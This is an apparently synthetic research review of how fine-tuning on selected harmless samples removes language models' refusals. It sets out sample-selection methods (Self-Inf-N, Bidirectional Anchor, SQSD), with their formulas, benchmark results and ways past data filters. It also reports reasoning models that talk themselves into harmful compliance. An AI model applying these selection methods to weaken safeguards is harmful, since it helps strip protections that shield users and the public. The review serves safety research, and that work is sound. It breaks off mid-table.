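# Fine-tuning on outlier benign samples and the loss of safety in language models

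## How harmless training data became a safety concern

A language model that refuses harmful requests can start answering them after further training on about 100 harmless examples. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported this for examples that have an unusually large effect on the model's error in predicting them. Training on 100 random examples from the same datasets did almost no damage to the model's safety.

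### Alignment, fine-tuning and who does it

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not teach it to refuse requests. Developers then train it to refuse harmful ones, a step called safety alignment. This step usually combines instruction tuning (training on example answers) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding the answers that human raters prefer).

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to a task. Each example, or sample, pairs a prompt with an answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the answer more probable after the prompt. It does this by lowering the loss, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. A benign sample contains nothing harmful. If a dataset holds only benign samples and no refusals, the loss does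 not measure whether the model still refuses harmful requests, so the model can gradually stop refusing them without any sign in the training figures.

Two groups of people fine-tune models. Some download open weights, such as Meta's Llama models, and train them on their own machines. Others upload a dataset to a fine-tuning service, which trains the model and gives them access to the result but not to the weights. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Other vendors still offer fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) marks the first anniversary of a service that lets customers fine-tune models on their own data, and Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes how Thomson Reuters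 further trains an open-weight model on company data.

### How researchers measure harm

Guan and colleagues used a test from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). Qi and colleagues drew up 11 categories of prohibited use, including malware and fraud, from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, and collected 30 harmful requests for each. These 330 requests are now called HEx-PHI. A second language model, the judge, receives the policy, the request, the answer and a rating guide, and rates the answer from 1 (very safe) to 5 (very harmful). The mean rating is the harmfulness score.

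In one of Qi and colleagues' experiments, half of the model's answers got the top rating and the other half averaged a little above 2. The overall mean was 3.58, which could mislead a reader into thinking that the model usually gave middling answers.

Many papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), for instance, counts the HEx-PHI requests whose answers a judge model labels unsafe. Papers use different requests, judges, and rating thresholds for harmful answers, so models with a 60% rate in two different papers may behave rather differently.

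Utility is measured alongside harm because a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests is of little use to an attacker if it can no longer write a useful paragraph. The utility score is the mean rating of a model's answers to 80 ordinary prompts from the benchmark MT-Bench.

### A few harmful examples, then ordinary data

Qi and colleagues tested whether alignment survives fine-tuning. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose weights anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service. They trained both on a series of datasets, each less suspicious-looking than the last. The table gives the share of the 330 requests whose answers received the top harm rating, before and after fine-tuning.

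| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedience" examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, one pass | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, one pass | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation.

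Fine-tuning Llama on ten harmful examples took five updates of its weights, and fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on them cost less than 20 cents. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes only fairly shallow changes to a model. The "obedience" examples were ten handwritten conversations that presented the model as an assistant that always complies. They contained no toxic language, and none of the moderation tools Qi and colleagues tried flagged them.

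The results in the last two rows started the line of research that led to the work of Guan and colleagues. Alpaca is a public set of about 52,000 instructions with answers that an OpenAI model generated. Dolly has about 15,000 that Databricks employees wrote. People use both to make models more helpful. Training on them weakened safety far less than training on harmful examples, but it still weakened safety in every case, with no attacker involved. Higher learning rates (larger steps at each update) and smaller batches (fewer examples per update) generally made the loss worse. Refusals weakened most for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning.

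Qi and colleagues offered two possible causes and did not decide between them. New training may overwrite old training, an effect called catastrophic forgetting, or training for helpfulness may work against harmlessness. They also predicted that attackers might look for the benign datasets that do the most harm.

### Which harmless examples do the damage

Fine-tuning Llama on about 52,000 Alpaca examples weakened its refusals less than fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples did, so the average Alpaca example cannot have much effect. The damage might come from small contributions by all the examples, or from only a few of them. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tried to identify the most damaging examples.

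Their main tool is the gradient. For a given example, the gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives how fast the loss on that example changes as each weight changes. One training step on example *z* moves the weights against its gradient. To a first approximation, the step lowers the loss on some other example *z′* by

learning rate × ( g(z) · g(z′) ),

where g stands for the gradient and the dot for the inner product, which is large and positive when the two gradients point the same way. A benign example whose gradient points the same way as that of a harmful example should therefore teach the model some of the same thing. The selection method that He and colleagues built on this, Bidirectional Anchor, works in four steps.

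1. Collect two small reference sets, the anchors. One holds ten harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other holds the same ten requests with safe answers.
2. Compute the gradient of every anchor example over the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of its answer, because the opening of an answer mostly settles whether it is a refusal. Average the gradients within each set, which gives a harmful direction H and a safe direction S.
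3. Compute the gradient g(z) of every candidate in the benign dataset.
4. Rank the candidates by g(z) · H − g(z) · S and keep the top 100.

The ranking worked only with the subtraction. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca by closeness to H alone, fine-tuning on the 100 closest examples produced an attack success rate of 46.6%, but the 100 farthest produced 53.1%. They attributed this failure to unknown confounding factors. With S included, the figures were 66.5% for the top 100 and 3.8% for the bottom 100. A plausible explanation is that both anchor sets contain the same requests, so the subtraction cancels the part of the gradients that comes from the topic and leaves the difference between complying and refusing.

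These rates are the share of 520 AdvBench requests for which GPT-3.5 gave the model's response a harmfulness rating of 5. The rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 0% before fine-tuning, 13.0% after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, and 65.8% after training on 100 openly harmful examples. This last rate was no higher than the rate after training on the selected benign examples. On Dolly, the selected examples gave 53.3% and random ones 8.2%, but the 53.3% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points over five runs. Training on all of Dolly gave 44.8%. The same Alpaca selections also weakened the safety of other models, including Llama-3-8B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B-Instruct, more than random samples did.

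Lists and maths problems were both common among the damaging examples. To test whether the format itself mattered, He and colleagues rewrote the answers in 100 random Alpaca examples as lists, which raised the attack success rate from 13.0% to 55.5%. A hundred random maths examples from Alpaca gave 56.3%. A good part of the effect can therefore be reproduced without using gradients to select examples, by choosing answers that open with something like "1." where a refusal would open with an apology.

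Guan and colleagues argued that a method that relies on anchors, which are outside sets of harmful and safe examples, will give results that vary with the anchors chosen. He and colleagues' selections support this to some extent. With anchors about illegal activities, 45 of the top 100 Alpaca examples were requests for a list; with anchors about hate speech, 32 were maths or unit conversions. Needing anchors seems a minor practical problem, since twenty short examples are easy to supply, but the idea behind the objection is more interesting. If a score that uses no harmful text can still find the damaging samples, then finding them requires no notion of harm.

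Guan and colleagues' replacement, Self-Inf-N, scores each sample without comparing it with others, by combining the sample's influence on its own loss with the length of its answer. The score relies on the size of the sample's gradient, which Bidirectional Anchor discards. When designing Bidirectional Anchor, He and colleagues had noticed that raw gradients favoured short samples, so they normalised every gradient and kept only its direction.

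### Fine-tuning attacks by the data they use

The history so far covers most of the ways fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, which differ in their training data. Openly harmful examples are the crudest kind and very effective per example, but a vendor who reads the upload can spot them. An attacker can also disguise harmful examples so that each looks innocuous. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reviews this approach alongside the use of benign examples.

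Benign data comes in three forms. Unselected data, such as the whole of Alpaca, does moderate damage to safety even when no one intends harm. Selected data consists of real entries from public datasets, chosen for their effect on safety; He and colleagues and Guan and colleagues study this kind. Specially written data is benign in content but created to weaken safety. In *Attack via Overfitting*, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) tested this kind on ten models and reported that ten question-and-answer pairs can be enough. Qi and colleagues' obedience examples are close to this last group, although a human reader can easily see their purpose.

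Selected data poses a problem for vendors that the other kinds do not. Specially written examples have to be created deliberately, but selected examples already appear in datasets that honest customers use. An upload containing them therefore doesn't show that the customer intends harm, and a customer could assemble a harmful mixture by accident.

### Reasoning models and audio models

Accidental loss of safety is not limited to Llama 2 and Alpaca. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) compared nine models that developers had trained to reason step by step on mathematics, code or science puzzles with the original models they were built from. The nine ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. On the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test, attack success rates were below 5% for the original models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning versions. Yong and Bach used a threshold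 of 2 out of 5 for a harmful answer, far lower than the one He and colleagues used. This inflates the rates somewhat, though the same threshold applied to the original models. For one family of models, the reasoning training had used only 1,000 examples.

In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, the model's written reasoning made up an innocent excuse for the user, for instance that the user must be a security professional. The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked some of them to classify the same requests as safe or unsafe, they answered "unsafe" 95–99% of the time. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training data of one 7-billion-weight model brought its refusal rate back above 95%.

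Audio models show the effect too, though less consistently. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) fine-tuned three models that take spoken questions. In the worst case, Kimi-Audio's rate of compliance with harmful requests on a spoken version of AdvBench rose from 4.62% to 87.12% after training on the quarter of a harmless dataset whose transcripts were closest to harmful requests. Training on a random quarter left the rate at 5.38%. Selection mattered much less for Audio Flamingo 3. Random samples raised its rate from 7.69% to between 14% and 25%, and samples that its own audio encoder placed near harmful speech raised it no more than that. The kind of similarity that predicted harm also varied by model, from the words used to the sound of the voice.

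Roh and colleagues kept the audio encoder, which turns sound into input for the language model, fixed during training, so the change must have occurred in the language model. They infer that their models still detect harmful content but have stopped refusing, whereas they think fine-tuning overwrites both abilities in text models. Yong and Bach's classification results cast doubt on that contrast, because their text models could still label the requests correctly. In the audio case, too, a system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests brought the success rate of such requests on AdvBench close to zero.

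## How the score picks samples

Self-influence is a sample's influence on its own loss. The measure comes from earlier research into which training examples shape a model's predictions, where researchers used it to find mislabeled examples.

### From one training step to self-influence

In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) proposed TracIn, a method for measuring how much one training example changes a model's loss on another example. The idea is to follow the loss on the second example through training and credit each change to the training example used at that step. If every step uses a single example, the credits add up exactly to the total change in loss over the run.

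Computing exact credits would require replaying the whole run, so Pruthi and colleagues approximate them. They estimate that a step on *z* lowers the loss on *z′* by about η g(z) · g(z′), where η is the learning rate. He and colleagues later used the same formula in Bidirectional Anchor. It is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as linear for small changes in the weights. Under this approximation, moving the weights from *w* to *w′* changes the loss on *z′* by g(z′) · (w′ − w), and a step of plain gradient descent on *z* makes w′ − w equal to −η g(z).

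For self-influence, *z* and *z′* are the same example, so the reduction is η g(z) · g(z) = η ‖g(z)‖², the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient.

The learning rate is the same for every sample and cannot affect their order, so Guan and colleagues leave it out. Their score is

Self-Inf(z) = ‖g(z)‖².

The paper's printed definition of the score uses the gradient of the model's output, but the derivation calls for the gradient of the loss. The gradient of an answer's probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so under the printed definition, answers to which the model assigns very low probability would tend to score low, when an outlier score should rank them high.

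The first-order approximation can be very accurate. On a small digit-recognition network with 240,000 weights, Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss. They also recommend summing the score over several saved versions of the model, because different versions reveal different errors. In one of their image experiments, scores from an early version placed more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, while scores from a later version placed more mislabelled trucks there. Guan and colleagues' formula uses only one version, the aligned model before fine-tuning.

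### Why odd examples score high

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The gradient is short when the model already gives the training token a probability close to 1, because there is little to correct, and usually long when the model strongly favours a different token. A mislabelled example is a clear case of the second, since the model has learned from the other examples to give a different answer.

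Pruthi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images. They gave 10% of the images the wrong label that a trained model rated most likely, trained a new model on the altered data, and ranked the images by self-influence. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. With the two other methods they tried, the top fifth contained less than half.

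An example can score high just because it is unusual for the model, even if it is correct. Guan and colleagues print ten of the Dolly samples that plain self-influence selected, and at least two are junk. One has the prompt "Test from Mike" and the answer "Answer from Mike", and another has the prompt "Tesrt". These look like leftovers from Databricks employees trying out the data-entry form.

The other eight are ordinary questions with very short answers. One asks how many strings a violin has, and the answer is "Four". A chat model would normally reply with a full sentence, so it gives the single word a low probability. An outlier in this sense is often just an answer in a format that the model would not have used. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) similarly describe their high-gradient samples as classification and question-answering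 tasks whose terse answers clash with the aligned model's wordy style.

### Why outliers might weaken safety

Guan and colleagues start from the idea that alignment training keeps a model within a safe range of behaviour. Ordinary safe samples fit inside this range, and harmful samples are outliers. Some benign samples are outliers too, and the hypothesis is that training on them can push the model's weights out of the safe region.

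In an appendix, Guan and colleagues cite two findings as partial support. Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed that harmful and harmless samples produce distinct patterns in a model's internal activations. Huang and colleagues (2024) showed that fine-tuning data with more harmful samples shifts a model's internal representations further. Even calling this partial support seems generous, because both findings concern harmful samples. Harmful samples may well be unusual and change a model a lot, but it does not follow that any unusual sample that changes a model a lot will make it less safe.

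Research on "safety basins", which Bach and colleagues use as their framework, fits the hypothesis better. Peng and colleagues (2024) shifted the weights of aligned models in random directions and found that the models kept refusing up to a certain distance, beyond which refusals dropped abruptly. If safety drops this abruptly in many directions, how far training moves the weights matters a good deal.

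The derivation above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for selecting useful training data, reworks TracIn's formula for this reason. If every gradient in a training run were ten times as long, Adam would take almost exactly the same steps. A sample with a long gradient still affects the update more than samples with shorter gradients in the same batch, but a training set made up entirely of long-gradient samples might not move the weights much further than a random set would.

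### The length bias

Guan and colleagues inspected the 100 samples with the highest self-influence and found that over 90% had exceptionally short answers, a pattern they call the length bias. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on these samples weakened its refusals, but the model also started answering in a word or two, which made it no use to honest customers and not much use to attackers. Its utility score fell from 5.40 to 1.58 with the Dolly samples and to 1.60 with the Alpaca samples.

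To test whether short answers were enough to cause the damage, Guan and colleagues grouped samples by answer length, drew 100 at random from each group, and fine-tuned the model on each set. Fine-tuning on answers of fewer than four tokens produced a very high harmfulness score. The test covered only HEx-PHI's 30 illegal-activity requests, though they describe this category as one of the hardest to break. The result suggests that much of plain self-influence's effect on safety came from picking short answers.

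Their explanation relies on Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), who argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that alignment depends mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. A model that opens with an apology goes on to refuse, but if it opens with something else, little in its safety training stops it from continuing.

When an answer is short, all of the training falls on its first few tokens. If the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens, the first five tokens get 5% of the weight in a 100-token answer and all of it in a five-token answer. Training on "Four" therefore teaches the model to give a bare answer where a refusal would have to start.

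Xia and colleagues described the preference for short answers in 2024, before Guan and colleagues ran into it, and called it "a well-known issue". They explained that when the loss is an average over tokens, an answer's gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients. These point in different directions and partly cancel, so longer answers tend to have smaller gradients. In their tests, this preference produced markedly worse models. They solved the problem by scaling every gradient to length 1 and comparing only directions, as He and colleagues later did in Bidirectional Anchor. This doesn't work for self-influence, because every sample would then score 1.

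### Adding the length back in

Guan and colleagues instead reward longer answers directly:

Self-Inf-N(z) = log(Self-Inf(z) + 1) + log(len(a) + 1),

where len(a) is the number of tokens in the answer *a*. The two samples below are invented to illustrate the effect, using natural logarithms.

| Sample | Self-influence | Answer length | Self-Inf-N | (Self-Inf + 1) × (length + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
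| A | 1,000,000 | 1 token | 13.8 + 0.7 = 14.5 | about 2 million |
| B | 100,000 | 99 tokens | 11.5 + 4.6 = 16.1 | about 10 million |

Sample A has ten times the self-influence of sample B, but B ranks higher because its answer is so much longer.

In another appendix, Guan and colleagues explain why they chose logarithms. Self-influence ranged from about 100 to 1,000,000 in their data, while answer length only went up to about 1,000 tokens. They argue that self-influence would therefore dominate if they simply added or multiplied the two numbers. This is right about adding but wrong about multiplying, at least for ranking. The sum of two logarithms is the logarithm of the product:

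log(Self-Inf + 1) + log(length + 1) = log[ (Self-Inf + 1) × (length + 1) ].

A larger number always has a larger logarithm, so ranking samples by Self-Inf-N gives the same order as ranking them by the product in the last column of the table. A product depends on relative differences, so it doesn't matter that one factor has much larger values than the other. Doubling the length of a long answer raises the product about as much as doubling its self-influence.

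There is a better reason for using the product. Take an answer of *n* tokens and assume again that the loss is an average. The squared length of its gradient is then

‖g‖² = (1/n²) × (sum of the squared lengths of the token gradients + sum of the inner products between different tokens' gradients).

If the token gradients are roughly uncorrelated, the inner products cancel out. If each token gradient also has a squared norm of about *c*, the first sum is *nc*, and ‖g‖² is about *c/n*. Self-influence is then inversely proportional to answer length, and multiplying it by length recovers *c*, a measure of how badly the model predicts a typical token in the answer. The survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) similarly reports that the gradient norm falls as a power of sequence length. In the estimate here, the norm is proportional to 1/√*n*.

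This is only a rough argument. Tokens in the same answer share a topic and a style, so their gradients probably point in somewhat similar directions. If so, multiplying by length overcorrects and favours long answers. The "+ 1" has a small effect in the other direction. Under the argument's original assumptions, the product is about c × (1 + 1/n), so a one-token answer scores nearly twice as high as a very long one.

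The argument also assumes that the loss is averaged over the answer's tokens. The training objective in Guan and colleagues' paper uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is a sum over its tokens. With a sum, the squared gradient length would be about c × n, so plain self-influence would favour long answers, and multiplying by length would strengthen that bias. Since they found a strong bias towards short answers, their code probably averages the loss.

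The new score chooses longer answers, though not always. Guan and colleagues print five of its selections from Dolly. One is the two-word answer "Moon River", which plain self-influence had also selected. The other four respond to prompts that include a passage of text. Two of these are bulleted lists, a format that He and colleagues had already linked to damaged safety, and one was meant to be a summary but repeats its source passage word for word. Models trained on the new selections wrote longer replies, and their utility scores rose to 3.48 for Dolly and 3.85 for Alpaca.

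### Size without direction

The main theoretical objection to Self-Inf-N is that it measures how strongly a sample changes the weights but not in which direction. For example, a sample might pair a harmless question with a refusal. An aligned model would normally answer the question, so it gives the refusal a low probability and the gradient is large. Training on many such samples would make the model refuse more often, but the score cannot distinguish them from samples that make it refuse less.

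This problem did not show up in Guan and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because of how they prepared the data. Before scoring, they removed samples with explicitly harmful text or stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot", which left 14,624 samples in Dolly and about 50,000 in Alpaca. They treated this as routine cleaning, following Qi and colleagues, but it also removed the samples most likely to strengthen refusals. The filter may therefore have partly made up for the score's lack of direction.

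One possible defence of the score is that long gradients tend to point in a dangerous direction anyway. Bach and colleagues suggest that long gradients occur where alignment changed the model's behaviour most, and that training on samples with long gradients therefore pulls the model back towards its pretrained state, before it learned to refuse. To test this, they compared gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones, using only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the model they examined.

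In the final layer, the longest 20% of the samples' gradients aligned slightly more closely with this direction than the middle 20% did. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In one group of weights in Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 0.119 for the longest gradients and 0.104 for the middle ones. In one group in Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.104 and 0.102. There was no difference in the middle layers. Bach and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the differences are too small to support a firm conclusion.

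The researchers also capped the length of gradients during training. In Qwen2.5-7B, which they fine-tuned on four benign datasets in turn, the cap only reduced the average attack success rate from 36.7% to 31.2%. If gradient length alone did the damage, the cap should have prevented most of it, so they conclude that the problem lies in the particular samples and not purely in the size of their gradients. That may be right, but they trained with a variant of Adam, which already evens out the size of the steps, so the cap changed the steps less than it would have under plain gradient descent.

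*Safety Offset Learning* attributes the loss of safety to what the training teaches. In its experiments, benign data weakened safety when it trained a model to answer requests that the model would otherwise have refused. The model could then carry the habit of answering over to harmful requests. This happened only when the change in behaviour was large and the model could not fit the training data by relying on some superficial feature of the prompts. In this account, the training always moves the model in the same direction, from refusing to answering.

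Guan and colleagues' samples do not fit this description very well. A question about violin strings gives an aligned model nothing to refuse, and training it to say "Four" mostly changes the form of its answer. Shallow alignment may connect the two accounts, since a model that learns to open with a bare answer also learns not to open with an apology. The accounts still differ in what they predict. Samples with equally long gradients should do about equal damage, whatever they teach, if the size of the gradient matters, but if its direction matters, only samples that make refusals less likely should do any.

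## What the selected samples did to models, and whether it holds up

Guan et al. ran their main test on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned all of its weights on 100 samples per experiment and ran each experiment three times. Qi et al. and He et al. had already used the same model. The table gives the mean harmfulness score with its standard deviation over the three runs, and the mean utility score.

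| Training data | Harmfulness (1–5) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 ± 0.14 | 5.40 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.55 ± 0.13 | 3.62 |
| All of Alpaca | 1.38 ± 0.16 | 3.92 |
| All of Dolly | 1.61 ± 0.29 | 3.36 |
| 100 random, Alpaca | 1.13 ± 0.08 | 3.61 |
| 100 random, Dolly | 1.21 ± 0.11 | 2.91 |
| 100 by Bidirectional Anchor, Alpaca | 3.52 ± 0.08 | 4.06 |
| 100 by Bidirectional Anchor, Dolly | 3.40 ± 0.26 | 4.01 |
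| 100 by Self-Inf-N, Alpaca | 3.47 ± 0.26 | 3.85 |
| 100 by Self-Inf-N, Dolly | 3.71 ± 0.10 | 3.48 |

Fine-tuning on random samples left the model about as safe as before, while the samples with the highest Self-Inf-N scores reduced safety about as much as openly harmful examples did. Self-Inf-N's harmfulness score was 0.31 higher than Bidirectional Anchor's on Dolly and 0.05 lower on Alpaca, but with only three runs behind each figure, neither difference means much. Selecting samples without anchors therefore did not reduce harmfulness, though it slightly reduced utility.

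Selecting outliers explains little of the drop in utility, since fine-tuning on random samples lowered the score at least as much, to 3.61 and 2.91. A customer who checked only the quality of ordinary answers would therefore have no reason to suspect the selected data.

### What counts as a harmful answer

An average score across HEx-PHI gives a request for investment tips the same weight as a request for malware, because tailored financial advice is one of the benchmark's 11 prohibited categories. Guan and colleagues show six answers from a model trained on Self-Inf-N samples. Three comply with requests about illegal activities. The other three are numbered lists of shares or cryptocurrencies, one of which has 75 entries and repeats several companies. The paper labels these lists as malware, physical harm and economic harm, probably by mistake.

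Such answers break the policy that the judge model applies and show that the fine-tuned model has stopped refusing, but they are weak evidence of how dangerous it has become. Six printed answers are also too few to estimate how much of the 3.71 comes from requests of this kind.

### Samples chosen by one model and used on another

Computing a gradient for every sample in a dataset takes a lot of computation on a large model, so it matters whether samples selected with a small model also affect larger ones. Guan and colleagues selected samples with Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained six other models on them. Four were of similar size (Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B), and two were the larger Llama 2 models, with 13 and 70 billion weights. To save memory, they trained the two larger models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They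 report that all six models became much more harmful.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the main experiment. The results appear as bar charts without printed values, and the charts compare each fine-tuned model only with the same model before fine-tuning. Without random samples as a control, a reader can't tell how much of the rise came from the selection and how much from fine-tuning itself. The control would have been most useful for the two large models, because their training used twice as many passes over the data as the main experiment and a learning rate 40 times as high. LoRA normally needs a higher learning rate than full-parameter fine-tuning, so the factor of 40 overstates how much more aggressive the training was, but it was still fairly aggressive.

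Qwen2-7B scored 1.63 after fine-tuning on random samples, 3.05 with Bidirectional Anchor and 3.22 with Self-Inf-N. The random samples provide a control here, and the gap is large. However, Guan and colleagues do not state whether Llama 2 or Qwen2 chose these samples, so this may not be a transfer result.

### Further training and dilution

Developers are unlikely to deploy a model fine-tuned on only the 100 selected samples, so Guan and colleagues also tested the samples alongside ordinary training data. In one experiment they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 samples first and then on 2,000 examples from Asclepius, a set of clinical questions and answers. The table shows the harmfulness score after the second stage at three learning rates.

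| Second stage | Bidirectional Anchor first | Self-Inf-N first |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate | 2.13 | 3.39 |
| Middle rate | 1.87 | 3.20 |
| Highest rate | 1.62 | 2.78 |

With the clinical data alone, the score was 1.31. Most of the damage from Self-Inf-N samples therefore remained, while most of the damage from Bidirectional Anchor's samples disappeared. This is the only result in the paper where Self-Inf-N clearly beats the older method. Guan and colleagues do not explain it and tested it on only one model.

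The other experiment mixed selected samples into 2,000 Dolly samples. They report that just 1%, or about 20 selected samples, made the model significantly more harmful than random samples alone did, and that small batches made the effect stronger.

This is hard to reconcile with another of their results. When they varied the number of selected samples, harmfulness peaked at around 50 to 100 and then declined as they added samples from further down the ranking. They suggest that the later samples contain more information unrelated to harm. If lower-ranked outliers can dilute the effect of the top 100, nearly 2,000 random samples should dilute the effect of 20 much more. Both results can be true, because a significant rise can still be small, but the 1% figure needs independent confirmation.

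### An independent test on three models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, tested Self-Inf-N as one of several baselines. They used it to select 100 Dolly samples and fine-tuned three models, first on these samples alone and then on the same 100 mixed with 1,900 ordinary Dolly samples. All figures are harmfulness scores on HEx-PHI.

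| Model | Before | 100 selected samples only | Ordinary Dolly only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.13 | 3.46 | 2.25 | 2.51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1.28 | 1.92 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 1.69 | 1.84 | 2.20 | 2.38 |

The main finding holds up on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Li and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes as Guan and colleagues and got a score of 3.46, close to the original 3.71. The claim that selected samples match openly harmful ones holds up less well, because harmful examples produced a score of 4.46, one point higher than the selected samples did.

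The other two models barely changed. Qwen2-7B's score rose by 0.15 to 1.84, whereas Guan and colleagues had reported 3.22. A difference in judges can't explain this gap. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead of the original judge, GPT-4o, but when they had five judge models rate the same 330 answers, these two gave mean scores of 3.58 and 3.57.

The learning rate explains more. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, Li and colleagues used a quarter of the rate that Guan and colleagues had used, and the original experiments had already shown that harm depends on it. But other data still did damage at the lower rate. Openly harmful examples raised both models' scores above 4.5, and ordinary Dolly samples, in much larger numbers, did more damage than the 100 selected ones. The selected samples may well need a higher learning rate to have their effect on these models, which would make them much less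 potent than harmful examples.

In the mixtures, the selected samples added 0.26, 0 and 0.18 to the score. The variances that Li and colleagues report imply a standard error of about 0.13 for each difference, not counting variation between training runs. The first difference is borderline, and the others could easily be due to chance. The selected samples made up 5% of this mixture, five times the share that Guan and colleagues found sufficient.

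The two results may differ because Guan and colleagues trained for one pass over their mixture and Li and colleagues for five. After five passes, ordinary Dolly samples alone had raised Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.13 to 2.25, which left less for the selected samples to add. If that explains the difference, the dilution result would apply mainly to light fine-tuning, where ordinary data does little harm.

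Li and colleagues then passed the mixtures through DataMan, a model that rates text quality, and removed the lowest-rated part. The table shows how many of the 100 selected samples remained.

| Share of the mixture removed | Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 58 |
| 30%, 50% or 70% | 83 | 58 |
| 90% | 39 | 12 |

Li and colleagues don't say which model computed the scores, but these numbers also offer a clue. Their openly harmful examples passed the filter at the same rate for all three models, so the filter itself did not vary. The two Llama models therefore probably shared one set of selected samples, while Qwen2 had another. If Qwen2's samples were selected using its own scores, the weak result on Qwen2 can't be attributed to poor transfer from Llama 2.

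Filtering changes the proportion of selected samples as well as their number. After it removes 90% of the mixture, the 39 surviving selected samples make up about a fifth of what remains. Even then, the mixture scored 2.05 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, against 1.65 for filtered ordinary data, and 1.67 on Llama-3-8B, against 1.73. Averaged over all three models and every level of filtering, including none, the mixtures with selected samples scored about 0.1 higher than ordinary data.

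### Direction instead of size

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's weights move during benign fine-tuning, then built a score that uses the direction, rather than the size, of a sample's gradient.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 3,000 harmful examples and recorded the resulting change in its weights, which they call a danger direction. They obtained a safety direction by training the model to prefer safe answers. They then fine-tuned the original model on benign data and measured how far its weights moved along each direction.

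When Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on 5,000 Dolly samples, its weights drifted steadily along the danger direction and hardly moved along the safety direction. A reward model's safety score for its answers fell from about 5 to below 1. The score had only dropped to 4 by the time the weights had drifted most of the way, then collapsed as the drift slowed. This fits the earlier findings on safety basins. The same drift appeared in all six combinations of three models and two datasets.

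One weakness of this interpretation is that part of the shared movement could come from the training method and have nothing to do with harm. Wang and colleagues obtained the danger directions by training on example answers, as they did with the benign data, but used a different method for the safety direction. They did show that pushing a model's weights along the danger direction makes it less safe, so the direction does capture something harmful. A direction obtained from another benign dataset would have shown how much of the drift is specific to danger.

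Their score, SQSD (short for Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), works in three steps.

1. Compute the change that one training step on sample *z* would make to each part of the model that LoRA trains, and scale it to length 1. Call this u(z).
2. For each part, compute u(z) · d − u(z) · s, where d and s are the danger and safety directions, also scaled to length 1.
3. Add up the results over all parts.

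The subtraction resembles the one in Bidirectional Anchor, but its directions come from full training runs instead of the gradients of ten examples. Step 1 discards the length of the gradient.

### Ranking a whole dataset

If a score measures risk, lower-ranked samples should do less damage. To test this, Wang and colleagues took five subsets of 1,000 samples from each ranking, going from top to bottom, and fine-tuned a separate model on each subset. The table gives the attack success rate on CategoricalHarmfulQA, a set of harmful questions, as judged by the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The SQSD figures use the danger direction from one of two harmful datasets.

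| Model and dataset | Self-Inf-N, top to bottom (%) | SQSD, top to bottom (%) |
|---|---|---|
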